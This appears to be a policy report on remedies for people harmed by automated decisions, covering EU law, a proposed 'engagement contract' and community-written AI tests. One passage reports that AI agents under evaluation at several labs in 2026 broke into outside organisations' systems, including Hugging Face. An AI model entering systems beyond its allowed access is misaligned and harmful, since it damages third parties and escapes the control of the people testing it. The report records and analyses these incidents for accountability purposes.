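People in this position cannot always get a court to hear their case. American states are generally immune from lawsuits in federal court, but people can seek an order to stop state officials from breaking federal law in the future. Elder's case fell within this exception because the state reassessed people every year and could make the same mistake again. But in a case that did not involve an algorithm, Smith (2025), writing for the same court, rejected a Nebraska woman's claim about defective Medicaid notices because the exception did not apply.

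### Rights in Europe

People in the European Union have more explicit rights under Article 22 of the GDPR, which has applied since 25 May 2018. They have a right not to be subject to a decision that software makes alone if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. There are exceptions for contracts, explicit consent and laws that authorise such decisions. If an organisation relies on a contract or consent, the person can put their side, contest the decision and demand that a human step in. A benefits office would usually rely on a law, which must contain its own suitable safeguards.

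The GDPR also entitles people to meaningful information about the logic of such a decision, normally within a month of asking. In one case, a phone company refused an Austrian customer a contract after an automated credit check. The EU's Court of Justice ruled in February 2025 that the customer was entitled to an understandable explanation of how the system had used their personal data, and that a formula was not enough.

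Article 22 covers only decisions based "solely" on automated processing, so a city can argue that the article does not apply if an official looks at each flag before stopping a payment. The court limited this argument in 2023, when it held that a credit score is itself an automated decision if the lender draws strongly on it. A claimant could argue the same about a model's flags if officials nearly always follow them, but only the city knows how often they do.

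When people make a decision based on a high-risk system's output, Article 86 of the AI Act entitles the person concerned to a clear explanation of the system's role and the main elements of the decision. It sets no deadline for the explanation and gives no right to a new decision. Article 85 lets anyone, including a charity or company, complain to the national authority if they have grounds to think somebody has broken the Act. The authority must take the complaint into account, but the article does not entitle the complainant to a decision.

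Article 85 has applied since 2 August 2026. Article 86 formally took effect on the same day, but the omnibus postponed most of the rules on high-risk systems to 2 December 2027, so a deployer could argue that nobody can use the Article 86 right before then. The delay also weakens Article 85 for now, because people can complain only about breaches of rules that already apply.

Groups get little from an individual right to an explanation. The 300 people whom the invented city's model wrongly flags may each receive a letter that accurately explains their own case, but none of them will learn from it that all 300 move often and pay their rent in cash. A charity could collect the letters and complain under Article 85. Kaminski and Malgieri propose a group right to contest, but it does not yet exist.

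Bystanders fare worse because Articles 22 and 86 protect only the person a decision is about. A daughter who gives up work to replace her father's lost care has no right to an explanation, and neither does a pedestrian hit by a driverless car. The pedestrian will have a clearer claim for compensation from 9 December 2026, when revised EU product liability rules will cover software in newly marketed products and let any injured person claim from the manufacturer. Those rules cover injury, damaged property and lost data, but not a stopped benefit or the daughter's lost wages.

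### A contract written in advance

Audrey Tang and the Oxford researcher Caroline Green propose settling most of these matters before a system starts. Their project, described in the University of Oxford's *Civic AI*, applies the political theorist Joan Tronto's work on care to AI. On the project's website, they suggest that every significant system have an "engagement contract", a public document, ideally one page long, with four headings.

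The contract's scope states what the system is for, what it must not do, and what data it uses and keeps. The obligations name a responsible person and set time limits based on how serious a case is. They also require the organisation to follow a citizens' assembly's recommendations or publicly explain why it won't (an adopt-or-explain rule). The "brakes" section lists what will pause the system or restore an earlier version, and who can order this, including a sufficient number of affected people. The last section covers remedies, with money set aside beforehand, and a record of changes that nobody can secretly alter.

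Appeals have deadlines of 48 hours for urgent cases, 7 days for standard ones and 30 days for complex ones. The table compares the proposal with the European rights.

| Part of the answer | GDPR, for decisions by software alone | AI Act, Article 86 | Engagement contract |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notice | Organisation must disclose such decisions | None; a separate article requires it | Every decision shows how to appeal |
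| Reasons | Meaningful information about the logic | The system's role and the decision's main elements | Reasoned reply to each challenge |
| Person with power | Human review, in some cases | None | Named officer, and a board that can pause the system |
| Deadline | Usually one month for information | None | 48 hours, 7 days or 30 days |
| Remedy | Compensation if the organisation broke the law | None | Correction, and compensation from reserved funds |
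| Preventing a repeat | A regulator may order changes | None | Public record of the repair, and a new test |

Tang and Green illustrate the contract with a fictional city that uses a "flood-bot" to handle flood relief payments. The bot has 48 hours to decide claims that affect people's livelihoods. It pauses if denials rise above 25 per cent in any district, and a rule reverts to its earlier version if appeals against it exceed 20 per cent. The contract ends after six weeks, when the housing office takes over the records and models.

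A citizens' assembly recommends accepting several kinds of proof that someone lived at a flooded address. The city adopts three: a utility bill, an employer's letter and a neighbour's statement. It rejects bank statements because, it says, they would exclude some people, and offers a sworn statement instead. The claims bot then denies 31 per cent of claims within 24 hours in a district where many people work night shifts. It refuses Elena, who works nights, because she has no paper lease. The oversight board pauses the system and withdraws the rule on proof of address, and emergency payments go out in the meantime. People whom the bot wrongly refused get an apology, a payment for the delay and faster treatment, and the reserved fund pays the same day.

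Later, speakers of one language report that the bot has mistranslated the rules. The fund pays them to write a test of its translations, and the bot fails it. Bilingual staff take over the doubtful cases, and later versions of the bot can then be required to pass the test before release.

### Floods of appeals, cost and strategic pauses

The contract is a proposal and the flood-bot is fictional, so there are no results by which to judge the thresholds. But the 25 per cent trigger would probably cause too many false alarms in small districts. Suppose a fifth of all claims are ineligible and a small district sends in 20 a day. Even a bot that makes no mistakes would, by chance, deny more than a quarter of the day's claims about one day in five. With ten such districts, at least one would set off the trigger on nearly nine days out of ten. A district with 200 claims a day would set it off only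 about one day in thirty. The trigger should therefore wait for a minimum number of claims, or be higher in small districts.

Arkansas is a rough test of both triggers. The trigger based on the share of people losing hours would have gone off well before 47 per cent had lost some. But the department told the court that it did not regularly count them, so the contract would also have to require counting. The trigger based on appeals might never have gone off. About 100 people went to Legal Aid in a year, or 2.5 per cent of the 4,000 who lost hours. Others may have appealed without Legal Aid, but 800 people would have had to appeal to reach the 20 per cent threshold.

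An appeals trigger is also easy to abuse. If a rule has decided 500 claims, 101 appeals are enough to remove it, and a chatbot can write that many in an afternoon. To prevent this, Tang and Green suggest on their website that only people with a verified connection to the system should be able to trigger a pause, without having to identify themselves publicly. They also propose limiting the rate of appeals from each community, while still giving priority to those directly affected.

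Checking for a connection is sensible, and a claim number would be enough. Limiting appeals by community is riskier, because a bad translation would produce a sudden rush of appeals from speakers of one language. It would be better to group appeals that make the same point, so that repeating a bad argument gives it no extra weight, then examine a sample quickly and withdraw the rule if many of them turn out to be right.

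Fast appeals are expensive because they require more reviewers. If a city's AI system decides 10,000 claims at once, one person in ten appeals and each appeal takes two hours to review, the city needs 2,000 hours of work. Finishing in 7 days would take about 57 reviewers working 35 hours a week, while finishing in 30 days would take about 13. If the city promises to decide appeals within 48 hours but doesn't hire enough people, its reviewers will probably approve whatever the system decided.

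A compensation fund is also expensive if the harm is serious. At the $120,000 each claimant received in the Arkansas settlement, a fund for a hundred similar cases would need $12 million. Tang and Green recognise that such requirements could exclude all but rich organisations. They suggest that smaller ones share an insurance pool, or accept an automatic pause instead of a fund when little money is at stake.

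Some people, such as a rival supplier or a politician who opposes the payments, may also want a pause for its own sake. The damage a pause does depends on what happens to claimants while the system is off. When Griffen lifted the ban in Arkansas, almost 2,400 applications for care were waiting and more than 2,800 people were overdue for their annual assessment. Legal Aid's lawyer, Kevin De Liban, said the department could have gone back to letting nurses decide. But the Arkansas Democrat-Gazette's *DHS told to apply disabled care tool* quotes an email from the federal Medicaid agency that ruled this out. The ban therefore protected people who already had hours of care but left new applicants with none.

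An engagement contract should therefore name the fallback, and the city should get any approval it needs before the system starts. Emergency payments are the right fallback after a flood, and they also stop a city from saving money by pausing the bot. Tang and Green describe these payments as reversible, but money a family has spent on food is hard to recover. In Arkansas, claimants who kept their care hours during an appeal could owe the state for that care if they lost, which must have discouraged some from appealing. The city could promise not to reclaim emergency payments from anyone who applied honestly, and accept the loss as part of the cost of using the bot.

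### People who never dealt with the system

An organisation harmed by an AI agent may not have a claim number or an office to contact, as a flood victim does. In 2026, AI agents under test entered the computers of organisations that had no part in the tests. In July, agents that OpenAI was evaluating broke into Hugging Face, a platform where people share AI models. Between 30 July and 9 September, Anthropic disclosed four incidents in which its models had entered outside systems. Meta and Google confirmed similar incidents, according to CNN's *An AI model from Meta also hacked another company during testing* (2026) and The Indian Express's *Gemini hacked three companies in first known breakout by Google’s AI* (2026).

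Such disclosures inform the public, but they are a poor substitute for notifying the people affected. An organisation needs to know which of its machines an agent entered and what the agent copied or changed. Its customers, who may never have heard of the company that ran the test, need to know whether their data was on those machines.

The investigations varied in independence. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, examined the attack on Hugging Face in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* (2026) and found that about 700 agents took part. Anthropic investigated its own cases in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) and concluded that its models had behaved recklessly but had not tried to conceal anything. The finding was fairly critical, but in Bovens's terms Anthropic was both actor and forum. METR was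 a separate forum, though any consequences depended on others.

The European Commission could impose some. It plans to open formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic as soon as December, according to a Bloomberg report cited by Reuters (2026). Some lawyers argue that the AI Act's research exemption covers such tests, as The Next Web reported in *EU investigates OpenAI and Anthropic over agent hacks, Euronews reports* (2026). If they are right, a complaint from an outside organisation under Article 85 would probably fail too.

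California sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026, alleging that the attack on Hugging Face was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards (Los Angeles Times, *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public by building AI without safeguards*, 2026). The court can make OpenAI answer questions and, if the state proves its case, impose consequences. But because the state brought the suit, a victory would not necessarily compensate Hugging Face or the people who use it. They might have to bring their own claims, for which they would need OpenAI's records of what its agents did.

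## How do affected people turn their concerns into a test?

When the flood-bot in Tang and Green's fictional city mistranslated its rules, people who spoke the language wrote a test instead of sending in more complaints, and the bot failed it. A complaint usually describes one bad answer, which a developer can dismiss as a fluke. With a test, people can ask the system hundreds of similar questions and count the bad answers before anyone has lost money.

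Turning complaints into a test takes seven steps. At each step the community makes a decision, and it usually needs some technical help to carry it out.

| Step | What the community decides | Technical help it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Collect concerns | Which problems matter most | Someone to record and sort them without losing the rare ones |
| Define what to measure | What counts as a good or a harmful result | Advice on what a test can observe |
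| Write the inputs | What people would really ask | Removal of personal details and near-duplicates |
| Write the rubric | What is essential and what is unacceptable | An expert to check the facts, and a trial on real answers |
| Choose the scorers | Whose judgement settles each point | Training, and checks on any automated judge |
| Set the pass mark | How much failure is tolerable, and for whom | Separate results for each group |
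| Decide what failure triggers | What has to happen to protect people | Advice on what the deployer can switch off or repair |

### A benefits chatbot in three languages

Suppose the invented city adds a chatbot that answers questions about housing benefit. English speakers ask 80 per cent of the questions, Polish speakers 15 per cent, and speakers of Tigrinya, a language of Eritrea and northern Ethiopia, 5 per cent. An advice charity offers to organise a test, and the city pays for it.

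The charity goes through its case files and pays people to attend a meeting in each language. English speakers mostly complain that the chatbot is vague about documents, while Polish speakers mostly complain that it uses words they have never seen in an official letter. A Tigrinya speaker says it told him to wait for a letter before reporting that his son had started work, and the city later reclaimed three months of benefit. Other Tigrinya speakers say it gives them a phone number that nobody answers in their language. Each group ranks its own concerns, because the English speakers' concerns would fill the list in a joint vote. A researcher can sort the concerns under headings but should read the headings back to each group, since a heading like "accuracy" could easily leave out the details of the man's story.

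"Accuracy" is also too vague to score. The claimants decide that an answer succeeds if someone who followed it would take the right step in time and lose no money they were owed. The charity's technical adviser points out that a test of the chatbot cannot measure whether anyone answers the phone, so that complaint goes to the city separately. The claimants choose to test short conversations rather than single answers, because people often leave out something important, such as who else lives in the home, and a good chatbot would ask. This means they also have to write replies to the chatbot's likely questions.

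Claimants then write the questions as they would type them on a phone, without the official terms. One parent writes, "my boy turned 18 last week still lives here do i tell you or wait". Tigrinya speakers write their own questions because translating the English ones, though cheaper, would miss questions that only Tigrinya speakers ask, such as how to prove a child's age when the birth certificate is in Eritrea. Each group writes 200 questions, for a total of 600. If the charity divided the 600 by each group's share of use, Tigrinya speakers would get only 30, too few for the charity to learn much about how well the chatbot serves them.

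For the parent's question, the rubric requires the answer to tell the parent to report the change now, give the deadline, and name a way to report it without a computer. A benefits adviser supplies the deadline. The claimants add a rule that any answer advising the parent to wait fails, because otherwise an answer could pass on the other three points despite advice that costs a family its rent. As a trial, two people separately score the same 20 answers. Where their scores differ, the rubric's wording probably needs work.

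Claimants are the best judges of whether an answer is clear, but a wrong answer that is confidently worded can look excellent to them. So they score clarity, each in their own language, while the benefits adviser scores correctness with an interpreter's help. An automated judge could score new versions of the chatbot overnight, but the charity should use it only in languages where its scores have matched human scores on a sample of answers.

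The city and the claimants agree on a pass mark of 90 per cent, but forget to say 90 per cent of what.

| Language | Share of questions | Success rate | Bad answers per 10,000 questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 80% | 94% | 480 |
| Polish | 15% | 85% | 225 |
| Tigrinya | 5% | 55% | 225 |

Let w be each group's share of the questions, s its success rate and T the pass mark. The city had in mind an average over all questions:

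w₁s₁ + w₂s₂ + w₃s₃ ≥ T

This gives 0.80 × 94 + 0.15 × 85 + 0.05 × 55 = 90.7, or about 91 per cent, so the chatbot passes. The claimants had assumed that every group must reach the mark, which is the same as requiring it of the group with the lowest rate:

min(s₁, s₂, s₃) ≥ T

The lowest rate is 55 per cent, so the chatbot fails.

The city has a reasonable argument for using the average. More than half of the 930 bad answers go to English speakers, and raising their success rate from 94 to 97 per cent would prevent 240 bad answers, more than making every Tigrinya answer perfect would. But a Tigrinya speaker is more than seven times as likely as an English speaker to get a bad answer, and using the average gives the city very little reason to fix this, because the chatbot would still pass if the Tigrinya success rate fell to 41 per cent.

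The claimants' rule has a drawback too, because poor answers in one small language can hold up a service that works well for nearly everyone else. At 90 per cent, the rule also fails the Polish answers, which are not that bad. A compromise is to require an average of 90 per cent and at least 80 per cent for each group, which would pass the Polish answers but still fail the Tigrinya ones.

The drawbacks of the stricter rule depend on what happens when the chatbot fails. If the city shuts down the whole chatbot, English speakers will resent it. The city could instead open the chatbot in English, offer a human adviser alongside each Polish answer, and send Tigrinya speakers to an interpreter until the chatbot passes a new test. The developer has to confirm that it can switch off one language without the others. If the city has no interpreter, Tigrinya speakers may prefer a chatbot that is right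 55 per cent of the time, with a warning, to nothing. They should decide this before the results come in. Whether the city must act on a failed test is a separate problem.

### Samiksha's health pilot

Samiksha, a project in India, has carried out several of these steps on real chatbots. Its partners are Microsoft Research India; Karya, which offers paid data work to people in poor and rural communities; and the Collective Intelligence Project, which also worked on Anthropic's public constitution. The Collective Intelligence Project's *Jhilmil*, which announced the pilot, explains that the partners went through civil-society organisations because these often know both the local context and the subject, and have strong reasons to want a say in AI.

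*Building Benchmarks from the Ground Up* (Hamna, Bhat and colleagues, 2026) describes the pilot, which ran from June to August 2025 and covered health questions in Hindi, Kannada and Malayalam. The researchers interviewed representatives of five health organisations, four of which already ran chatbots, about what people ask and what makes an answer good or bad. They had planned to collect example questions with ideal answers, but soon switched to freer conversations. They identified eight themes in their notes, such as maternal health and care for older relatives, and added a catch-all category.

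Fifteen paid workers, five for each language, wrote 810 questions that they might put to a doctor, nurse or pharmacist. They could skip any topic they found uncomfortable. One woman wanted to know the risks of a vaginal birth six years after a Caesarean. Another question was whether wearing jeans at night makes women less fertile, as a friend had claimed. Someone with diabetes disliked taking tablets and wanted to manage without them. One writer asked whether to follow the older women in the family, who said to breastfeed immediately after birth, or the hospital doctors, who prevented it. Another asked how to complain about a public health centre that demanded money for everything. A medical exam would contain few of these questions, because the difficulty is often about relatives, money or whom to believe.

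Even so, the workers were not typical of the patients these organisations serve. They were between 19 and 36 years old, 14 of the 15 had university-level education, and all used chatbots regularly. Questions about care for older people therefore came from their children's or grandchildren's generation. The researchers' example questions also seem to have influenced the workers. An example about snakebite led to several questions about rat bites.

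The invented questions tended to be less urgent than the questions people ask in practice. The workers also took real questions from chatbot records that the organisations had shared and adapted them into the three languages. Some, such as one about how to take "the shadow pill", were hard to translate without medical knowledge. Others did not work well without the rest of the conversation. The researchers left all 780 adapted questions out of the evaluation, but they still suggest that future tests draw on chatbot records and online forums for more urgent questions.

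Karya paid Rs 10 for each question and Rs 20 for each rating task. Each writer produced about 54 questions, which would have earned Rs 540, or a little over six dollars. The five organisations received no payment.

Three models answered the questions: Alibaba's Qwen3, Meta's Llama 3.1 and Sarvam-M, which an Indian company built. Twenty-three workers, 12 of whom had also written questions, rated the answers. They marked each answer "yes", "somewhat" or "no" for whether it was clear, helpful, apparently accurate, and complete without being too long, and explained their reasons in a voice note. They also compared answers in pairs and picked the better one. Some workers criticised the chatbot much more freely once they were reassured that they were not the ones being tested.

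Two automated judges, GPT-4o and Sarvam-M, applied the same four criteria. They gave nearly every answer close to full marks, while people's scores varied about four times as much relative to the average. Hamna and colleagues measured agreement by correlation, where 1 means two sets of scores rise and fall together and 0 means they are unrelated. The judges' scores had a correlation of about 0.40 with each other, but only about 0.13 with people's scores. Disagreement among the people, who found accuracy especially hard to judge, may explain some of that gap. But people also marked answers down for missing information and clumsy language that the judges overlooked.

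In the paired comparisons, people preferred Qwen3, while GPT-4o preferred Sarvam-M. The researchers had made Sarvam-M a judge partly to see whether it would favour its own answers, but it preferred Qwen3, as people did.

### Eleven languages and seventeen models

*Samiksha*, by Bhat, Hamna and colleagues, is a much larger study that added law, education and finance to health. It covered 11 languages, including Indian English, and 23,785 questions, or about 540 for each language and subject. The researchers consulted 14 organisations, although their breakdown by subject adds up to 13. The organisations were again unpaid. Bhat and colleagues say that Karya pays its workers substantially more than the Indian minimum wage, but whether people paid per question earn that much depends on how quickly they can think of questions.

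Workers wrote the questions in their own languages, and language experts rejected any that sounded like a textbook. One worker described joining a company that never put the salary in writing, being paid very little and feeling unable to leave. Another asked whom to contact when a pension is late. A third wanted to work with computers, but their family wanted them to become a doctor.

The rubric also changed. Because the pilot's workers had struggled to judge accuracy, the new form asked whether they would trust the answer.

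| Criterion | Scores 3 | Scores 2 | Scores 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Content (irrelevant, incomplete, too long, too short) | No problem | One problem | Two or more |
| Language (mistakes, poor word choice, poor flow, hard to understand) | No problem | One problem | Two or more |
| Trust | Would trust it completely | Would check it first | Would want an expert to check it |
| Local knowledge | Complete | Partial | None |

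The overall score is the average of the four. This is easy to calculate but can produce odd results. An answer that nobody can understand has one language problem and scores 2, while an understandable answer with a spelling mistake and a clumsy sentence has two and scores 1. The researchers recorded −1 when workers said they couldn't judge local knowledge. Those scores have to be left out of the average, or an otherwise perfect answer falls from 3 to 2. Dangerous advice has no special weight, so good grammar can partly make up for it.

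Seventeen models answered the questions. Three of them produced such poor output that only the automated judges scored them, and people assessed the other 14. People made about 150,000 assessments, either rating a single answer or choosing between two.

Four open-weight models served as automated judges. The study reports 1.6 million automated evaluations in its summary and 1.3 million in two other places. The higher number fits the design better. Four judges scoring 16 models on all 23,785 questions, and a seventeenth model on the Hindi and English ones, would produce about 1.54 million scores before any comparisons between two answers.

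People gave the models an average of 2.57 out of 3, and the best and worst models were only 0.25 points apart. Health answers scored lowest. The models differed most in local knowledge. When asked in Bengali whether it is safe to pay an electricity bill online, one model recommended payment services from Bangladesh, where most people also speak Bengali. The test was partly at fault because the researchers had not told the models where the user lived, but it would have been better for the model to ask.

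High scores did not mean that people were happy with the answers. When they compared two answers, they said both were bad 24 per cent of the time and both were good less than 1 per cent of the time.

### The GPT-5 paradox

The automated judges ranked OpenAI's GPT-5 first of all the models, but the people who rated answers one at a time ranked it last of 14. Bhat and colleagues call this the "GPT-5 paradox" and suspect that GPT-5's answers contain patterns that automated judges score highly. In the sample of answers they read, GPT-5's tended to be long, full of jargon and poorly adapted to India.

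But when people compared answers in pairs, they ranked GPT-5 second overall, and first in Kannada and Telugu. This is possibly because the rating form asked them to tick faults, including excessive length, and a long answer gave them more to tick. With two answers side by side, they may have preferred the more thorough one despite its faults. If so, the choice of task affected the ranking about as much as the choice between human and machine judges. A community writing a test should probably try both tasks on a small sample before deciding which one matches what its members mean by "better".

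GPT-5 was the extreme case, but people and judges often disagreed about other models too. The overall agreement between their rankings was 0.27 on Kendall's tau, a scale where 1 means the same order and −1 the reverse. If there are no ties, this means people and judges put about 64 of every 100 pairs of models in the same order, compared with 50 expected by chance. The judges also gave high marks for local knowledge, although, as Bhat and colleagues acknowledge, the judges had no real basis for scoring it because they saw only the question and the answer.

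The automated judges did better when shown examples of answers on which two people had fully agreed. With these examples, Sarvam-M ranked GPT-5 sixth instead of first, and its overall ranking came much closer to people's. Newer models have since replaced most of those in the study, so the ranking matters less now. The disagreement between the judges and people is still a good reason to check any automated judge against people before relying on it.

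### Who had the final say?

Civil-society organisations suggested topics and described good answers, and the workers wrote the questions and gave the ratings. But the three research partners turned the interviews into themes and a rubric, chose the models, and decided how to combine the scores.

In the Samiksha pilot, the organisations stressed that a good health chatbot should start by asking for missing details, because people rarely mention everything at first. They also wanted answers to take account of a patient's family. The pilot tested one question and one answer at a time, so it couldn't reward a chatbot for asking first, and neither request became a separate criterion.

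The organisations also disagreed with one another. One preferred a reassuring and slightly optimistic answer that sent the person to a nearby clinic, while another wanted complete facts with references. The researchers settled this themselves by writing a general rubric that allows for both views, which may have been a sensible compromise.

In the larger study, the researchers held workshops with 11 experts from six organisations, on health, education and finance but not law. The experts rated some answers against criteria the researchers had already chosen, then discussed what was missing. Health experts wanted firm prohibitions. For example, a chatbot that tells someone to see a doctor urgently should not also suggest yoga, because a frightened person may choose the yoga. An expert from Nagaland, in the north-east, said the models kept recommending careers in digital technology, although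 many young people there hoped to move to a city and train in beauty and spa work. Finance experts objected that answers assumed people had bank accounts and could travel freely, though many rural women cannot. The main rubric had no separate item for any of these points.

The researchers worked this way because the organisations said they could manage a few one-hour sessions but not weeks of writing questions and scoring answers. An organisation that gives a few unpaid hours can hardly control the design and might not want the responsibility. Hamna and colleagues plan to pay organisations in future and let them review topics, questions and rubrics. By contrast, *Measuring Preferred Representation in AI-generated Images with Community Scorers* (2026) describes paid contracts with three disability organisations, whose project leads guided the work from definitions to scoring.

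Microsoft also had an interest in the results because it made Phi-4, one of the 17 models. Phi-4 did not come first in any of the study's overall rankings, and there is no sign that Microsoft favoured it. A community would still be wise to ask for the final say on the rubric when one of its partners sells the kind of product being tested.

### Anyone can draft a test

The Collective Intelligence Project also created Weval, a free website where people can write and run their own tests of language models. The project's *Why You Should Care About AI Evaluations* introduces Weval with an imaginary doctor in Mumbai. When she describes a patient with joint pain, tiredness and hair loss, her chatbot suggests malnutrition and infections from poor sanitation, although the patient eats well and has good hygiene. The doctor suspects an autoimmune disease, and with Weval she could turn the case into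 a test and try it on several popular models. The project's *Notes on building collective intelligence into evals* lists other possible users, such as domestic violence support networks in Mexico that need to know whether a chatbot can sustain counselling in Spanish.

A Weval test is a text file called a blueprint. Its author writes a question and, under the word "should", lists what a good answer would do. For the parent whose son has turned 18, the list might begin with "tells the parent to report the change now". The author can give some points more weight than others, or define two ways for an answer to be right, which would suit the Indian organisations that disagreed about reassurance. According to Weval's documentation, an author can also write a conversation with several model replies and check whether the model asked a clarifying question before giving advice, which is almost exactly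 what the Indian health organisations wanted.

People can draft a test in Weval's online editor, try it on live models and then propose it for the public library. The library is meant for civic subjects such as human rights, discrimination and mental health crises, although the editor can be used for other subjects too. Weval automatically reruns the tests in the library, so the person who wrote a test can see whether a model does worse on it after an update.

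People who write their own tests therefore have far more control than the organisations in Samiksha did. But unless they choose other scorers, two automated judges decide whether an answer meets each point, and Samiksha's results give reason to be cautious about such judges, especially outside English. A clinic could reduce the risk by scoring 50 answers itself and comparing its scores with the judges'. Because anyone can write a test, it may also represent only one person's views. The doctor in Mumbai knows her patients' illnesses, but she may not know what they would want a chatbot to say to them, and the blueprint format doesn't require her to ask.

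### Starting from everyday conversations

Samiksha's workers had to imagine what they would ask, whereas *MonitrLLM* (Ojewale, Encarnación and colleagues, 2026) starts from conversations that people have had anyway. The tool is a browser extension. After using ChatGPT, a person opens a short form, says what they were trying to do and how it went, rates their satisfaction from 1 to 5, and pastes a link to the conversation. They can delete the report later.

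In a two-week trial, 26 students at an American university submitted 206 reports, of which the researchers could analyse 194. The students were not paid a fee but could win one of six $50 gift cards. Their average satisfaction was 4.19 out of 5, yet 45 of the conversations (23 per cent) had failed. The researchers counted a failure only if the student's own score or comments indicated one. In the most common kind of failure, with 15 cases, ChatGPT answered a different question from the one the student meant.

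Conversations with follow-up questions failed 30 per cent of the time, compared with 12 per cent for those with a single question. A company that measures how long people keep talking could therefore mistake frustration for interest. In one conversation that looked like a success from the transcript alone, a student sent 16 follow-up messages and gave a score of 4, but noted that about a tenth of the information was wrong.

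A form like this would be a good way to collect concerns about the benefits chatbot and real questions people have asked it. It would be less suitable for measuring how often the chatbot fails, because people choose which conversations to report. Claimants would also have more to lose than students, since their conversations might mention illness, debt or a new partner. The advice charity should therefore hold the reports, rather than the benefits office.

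Ojewale and colleagues describe MonitrLLM as community-centered, but they admit that they wrote the form and the failure categories without the students. Other groups can change the form, and the researchers recommend that future participants help design it before data collection starts.

### Disabled people write their own image prompts

A Google study, *Toward Community-Led Evaluations of Text-to-Image AI Representations* (2025), tried a more open method with systems that generate images from text. It recruited 21 people with a range of disabilities, health conditions and accessibility needs. Participants chose their own subjects, wrote prompts in the words they preferred, looked at the pictures and tried to improve them by editing the prompts.

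Editing the prompts matters because developers often suggest better prompts as a remedy for bad images. The participants found that rewording mostly failed to improve how the images represented them. A fixed list of prompts would have shown that the first images were bad, but it would not have tested the developers' advice. The method also gave the researchers a vocabulary for later tests and revealed harms in which disability overlapped with race and class.

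Some participants also described being harmed by what they saw. It is hard for testers to stay detached when they ask for a picture of someone like themselves and repeatedly get a demeaning one. Organisers of similar studies should warn participants, let them stop without losing their pay, and ask for no more attempts than necessary.

| Design | Source of the inputs | Who writes the criteria | Who scores |
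|---|---|---|---|
| Samiksha | Paid workers, on themes from organisations | Researchers, after interviews | Paid workers and automated judges |
| Weval | The test's author | The test's author | Two automated judges, unless the author changes them |
| MonitrLLM | Users' real conversations | Researchers, in the trial | Users report the outcome; researchers classify failures |
| Google's image study | Participants' own prompts, which they then edit | No fixed list; participants choose what to look for | Participants |

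### When people cannot try the system themselves

All four designs test systems that an ordinary person can use. Claimants cannot type questions into the model that selects claims for review, as they could with a chatbot, but the same steps still work with different inputs. Claimants and advice workers could invent claim files based on cases that went wrong, such as someone who moved twice in a year to escape a violent partner, and say which should not lead to a review. They could also write pairs of files that differ in only one detail, such as whether rent is paid in cash, to see whether that detail changes the result.

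The city would then have to run the files through the model, or let an independent tester do it. A driver who wants to test a plate reader also needs the police to add an invented car to the hot list, mark it as recovered and see how long the alerts continue. People with the least choice about a system therefore depend most on its deployer for access to test it, and they should ask for that access before spending months writing questions.

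## How reliable are tests written by communities?

In the invented city's test, the benefits chatbot answered Tigrinya speakers well only 55 per cent of the time. A developer who dislikes this result might question the test's validity (whether it measures what it is meant to), for example by arguing that the claimants marked down correct answers that sounded rude. Or the developer might question its reliability (whether it would give the same result again) by arguing that another 200 questions, or other scorers, would have produced a different number.

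A test can be reliable without being valid. If a camera company counts how many plates its cameras read correctly, it will get much the same figure every week, but that figure is a poor measure of how often police stop the wrong driver. Tests written by affected people tend to have the opposite weakness. The people writing them usually know what matters, but they are few and have little time, so chance and individual habits can influence the result.

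### What affected people notice

Nathan Matias founded the Citizens and Technology Lab at Cornell University, and Megan Price runs the Human Rights Data Analysis Group (HRDAG), which uses statistics to investigate human rights violations. *How public involvement can improve the science of AI* (Matias and Price, 2025) argues that people with experience of a system improve an evaluation's design, its data and the interpretation of its results. Price explains in HRDAG's *The Data are Clear* (2025) that many scientists think involving the public is ethically right but fear it makes the science worse.

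The best case for tests written by communities comes from Chicago, where the police department for years published only its own summaries of residents' complaints about officers. After a judge ordered it in 2020 to release the full text, the Invisible Institute, a local non-profit, recruited hundreds of volunteers to read and categorise complaints. It then worked with HRDAG to train a model on the volunteers' labels and sort the rest. Some complaints that the volunteers classed as sexual assault or rape appeared in the police summaries as something more routine, such as an improper search. A model trained on the police categories would probably have repeated this error and still scored well on a test that used the same categories. The volunteers also noticed many complaints that police had ignored missing person reports. Two researchers followed this up in an investigation that won a Pulitzer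 Prize.

HRDAG's *New Research Shows Community Engagement Improves the Validity and Reliability* (2025) lists five ways the public can help. Before a test starts, people who disagree can commit to accepting its result, which Matias and Price call equipoise. Patients can point out a bad measure, such as using the cost of someone's care to represent their health, since costs also fall when sick people stop seeing a doctor. The public can help explain why a system behaves as it does and correct biased inferences from its data. For example, HRDAG and the American Civil Liberties Union found that Allegheny County's family-screening tool unfairly placed some families in its high-risk group. Finally, affected people can help interpret the results.

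Matias and Price make a persuasive argument, but they rely partly on projects they worked on themselves, and a case where participation helped doesn't show how often it helps. Other evidence is thin. *Co-research in the development of AI and digital health tools*, a systematic review of work on cancer care, found that most studies measured whether people liked a tool and could use it, and that few checked whether participation had made the tool fairer.

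*Evaluating AI-Generated Images of Cultural Artifacts with Community-Informed Rubrics* (Johnson, Sudharsan and colleagues, 2026) more directly compares rubrics based on what a community said with rubrics that a language model wrote alone. The researchers held hour-long workshops with 27 people: ten blind or partially sighted people in Britain, nine current or former residents of Tamil Nadu and eight of Kerala. Participants discussed real and AI-generated pictures of six objects, including a guide cane, a braille notetaker and a drum called the mridangam. The researchers then turned their comments into short lists of yes-or-no criteria, and GPT-4o wrote its own criteria for the same objects.

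GPT-4o's rubric for the braille notetaker required a display for visual feedback, which is no use to blind users. Its rubric for the drum left out the black disc that gives the instrument its tone. But its rubric for the Kasavu saree, a white and gold garment from Kerala, was close to the community's. A model's draft can therefore save time if someone who knows the object checks it. Factual knowledge alone couldn't settle which kind of braille notetaker pictures should show. The devices come with either a braille keyboard or an ordinary one, and the blind participants wanted the braille version.

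People can also find faults in the categories that researchers and models share. In *When Youth Enter The Chat*, Santos-Deonizio, Malamut and colleagues (2026) used GPT-5.1 to label sentences from recorded maths lessons as questions, claims, off-task talk and so on. They first checked the model's labels in the usual way, against labels from six adults with experience in education. Then they asked four students from one class of 13- and 14-year-olds about the labels on the students' own conversations.

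The students agreed with most of the labels. But a boy called Diego had said he felt the answer was 28 "for some reason", and the model labelled this a claim. Diego said he had only been guessing, and asked, "There's no guess?" The researchers had not included that category. The adults had used the same list of labels, so comparing the model's labels with theirs could not have revealed the gap, and a better model would have had the same problem.

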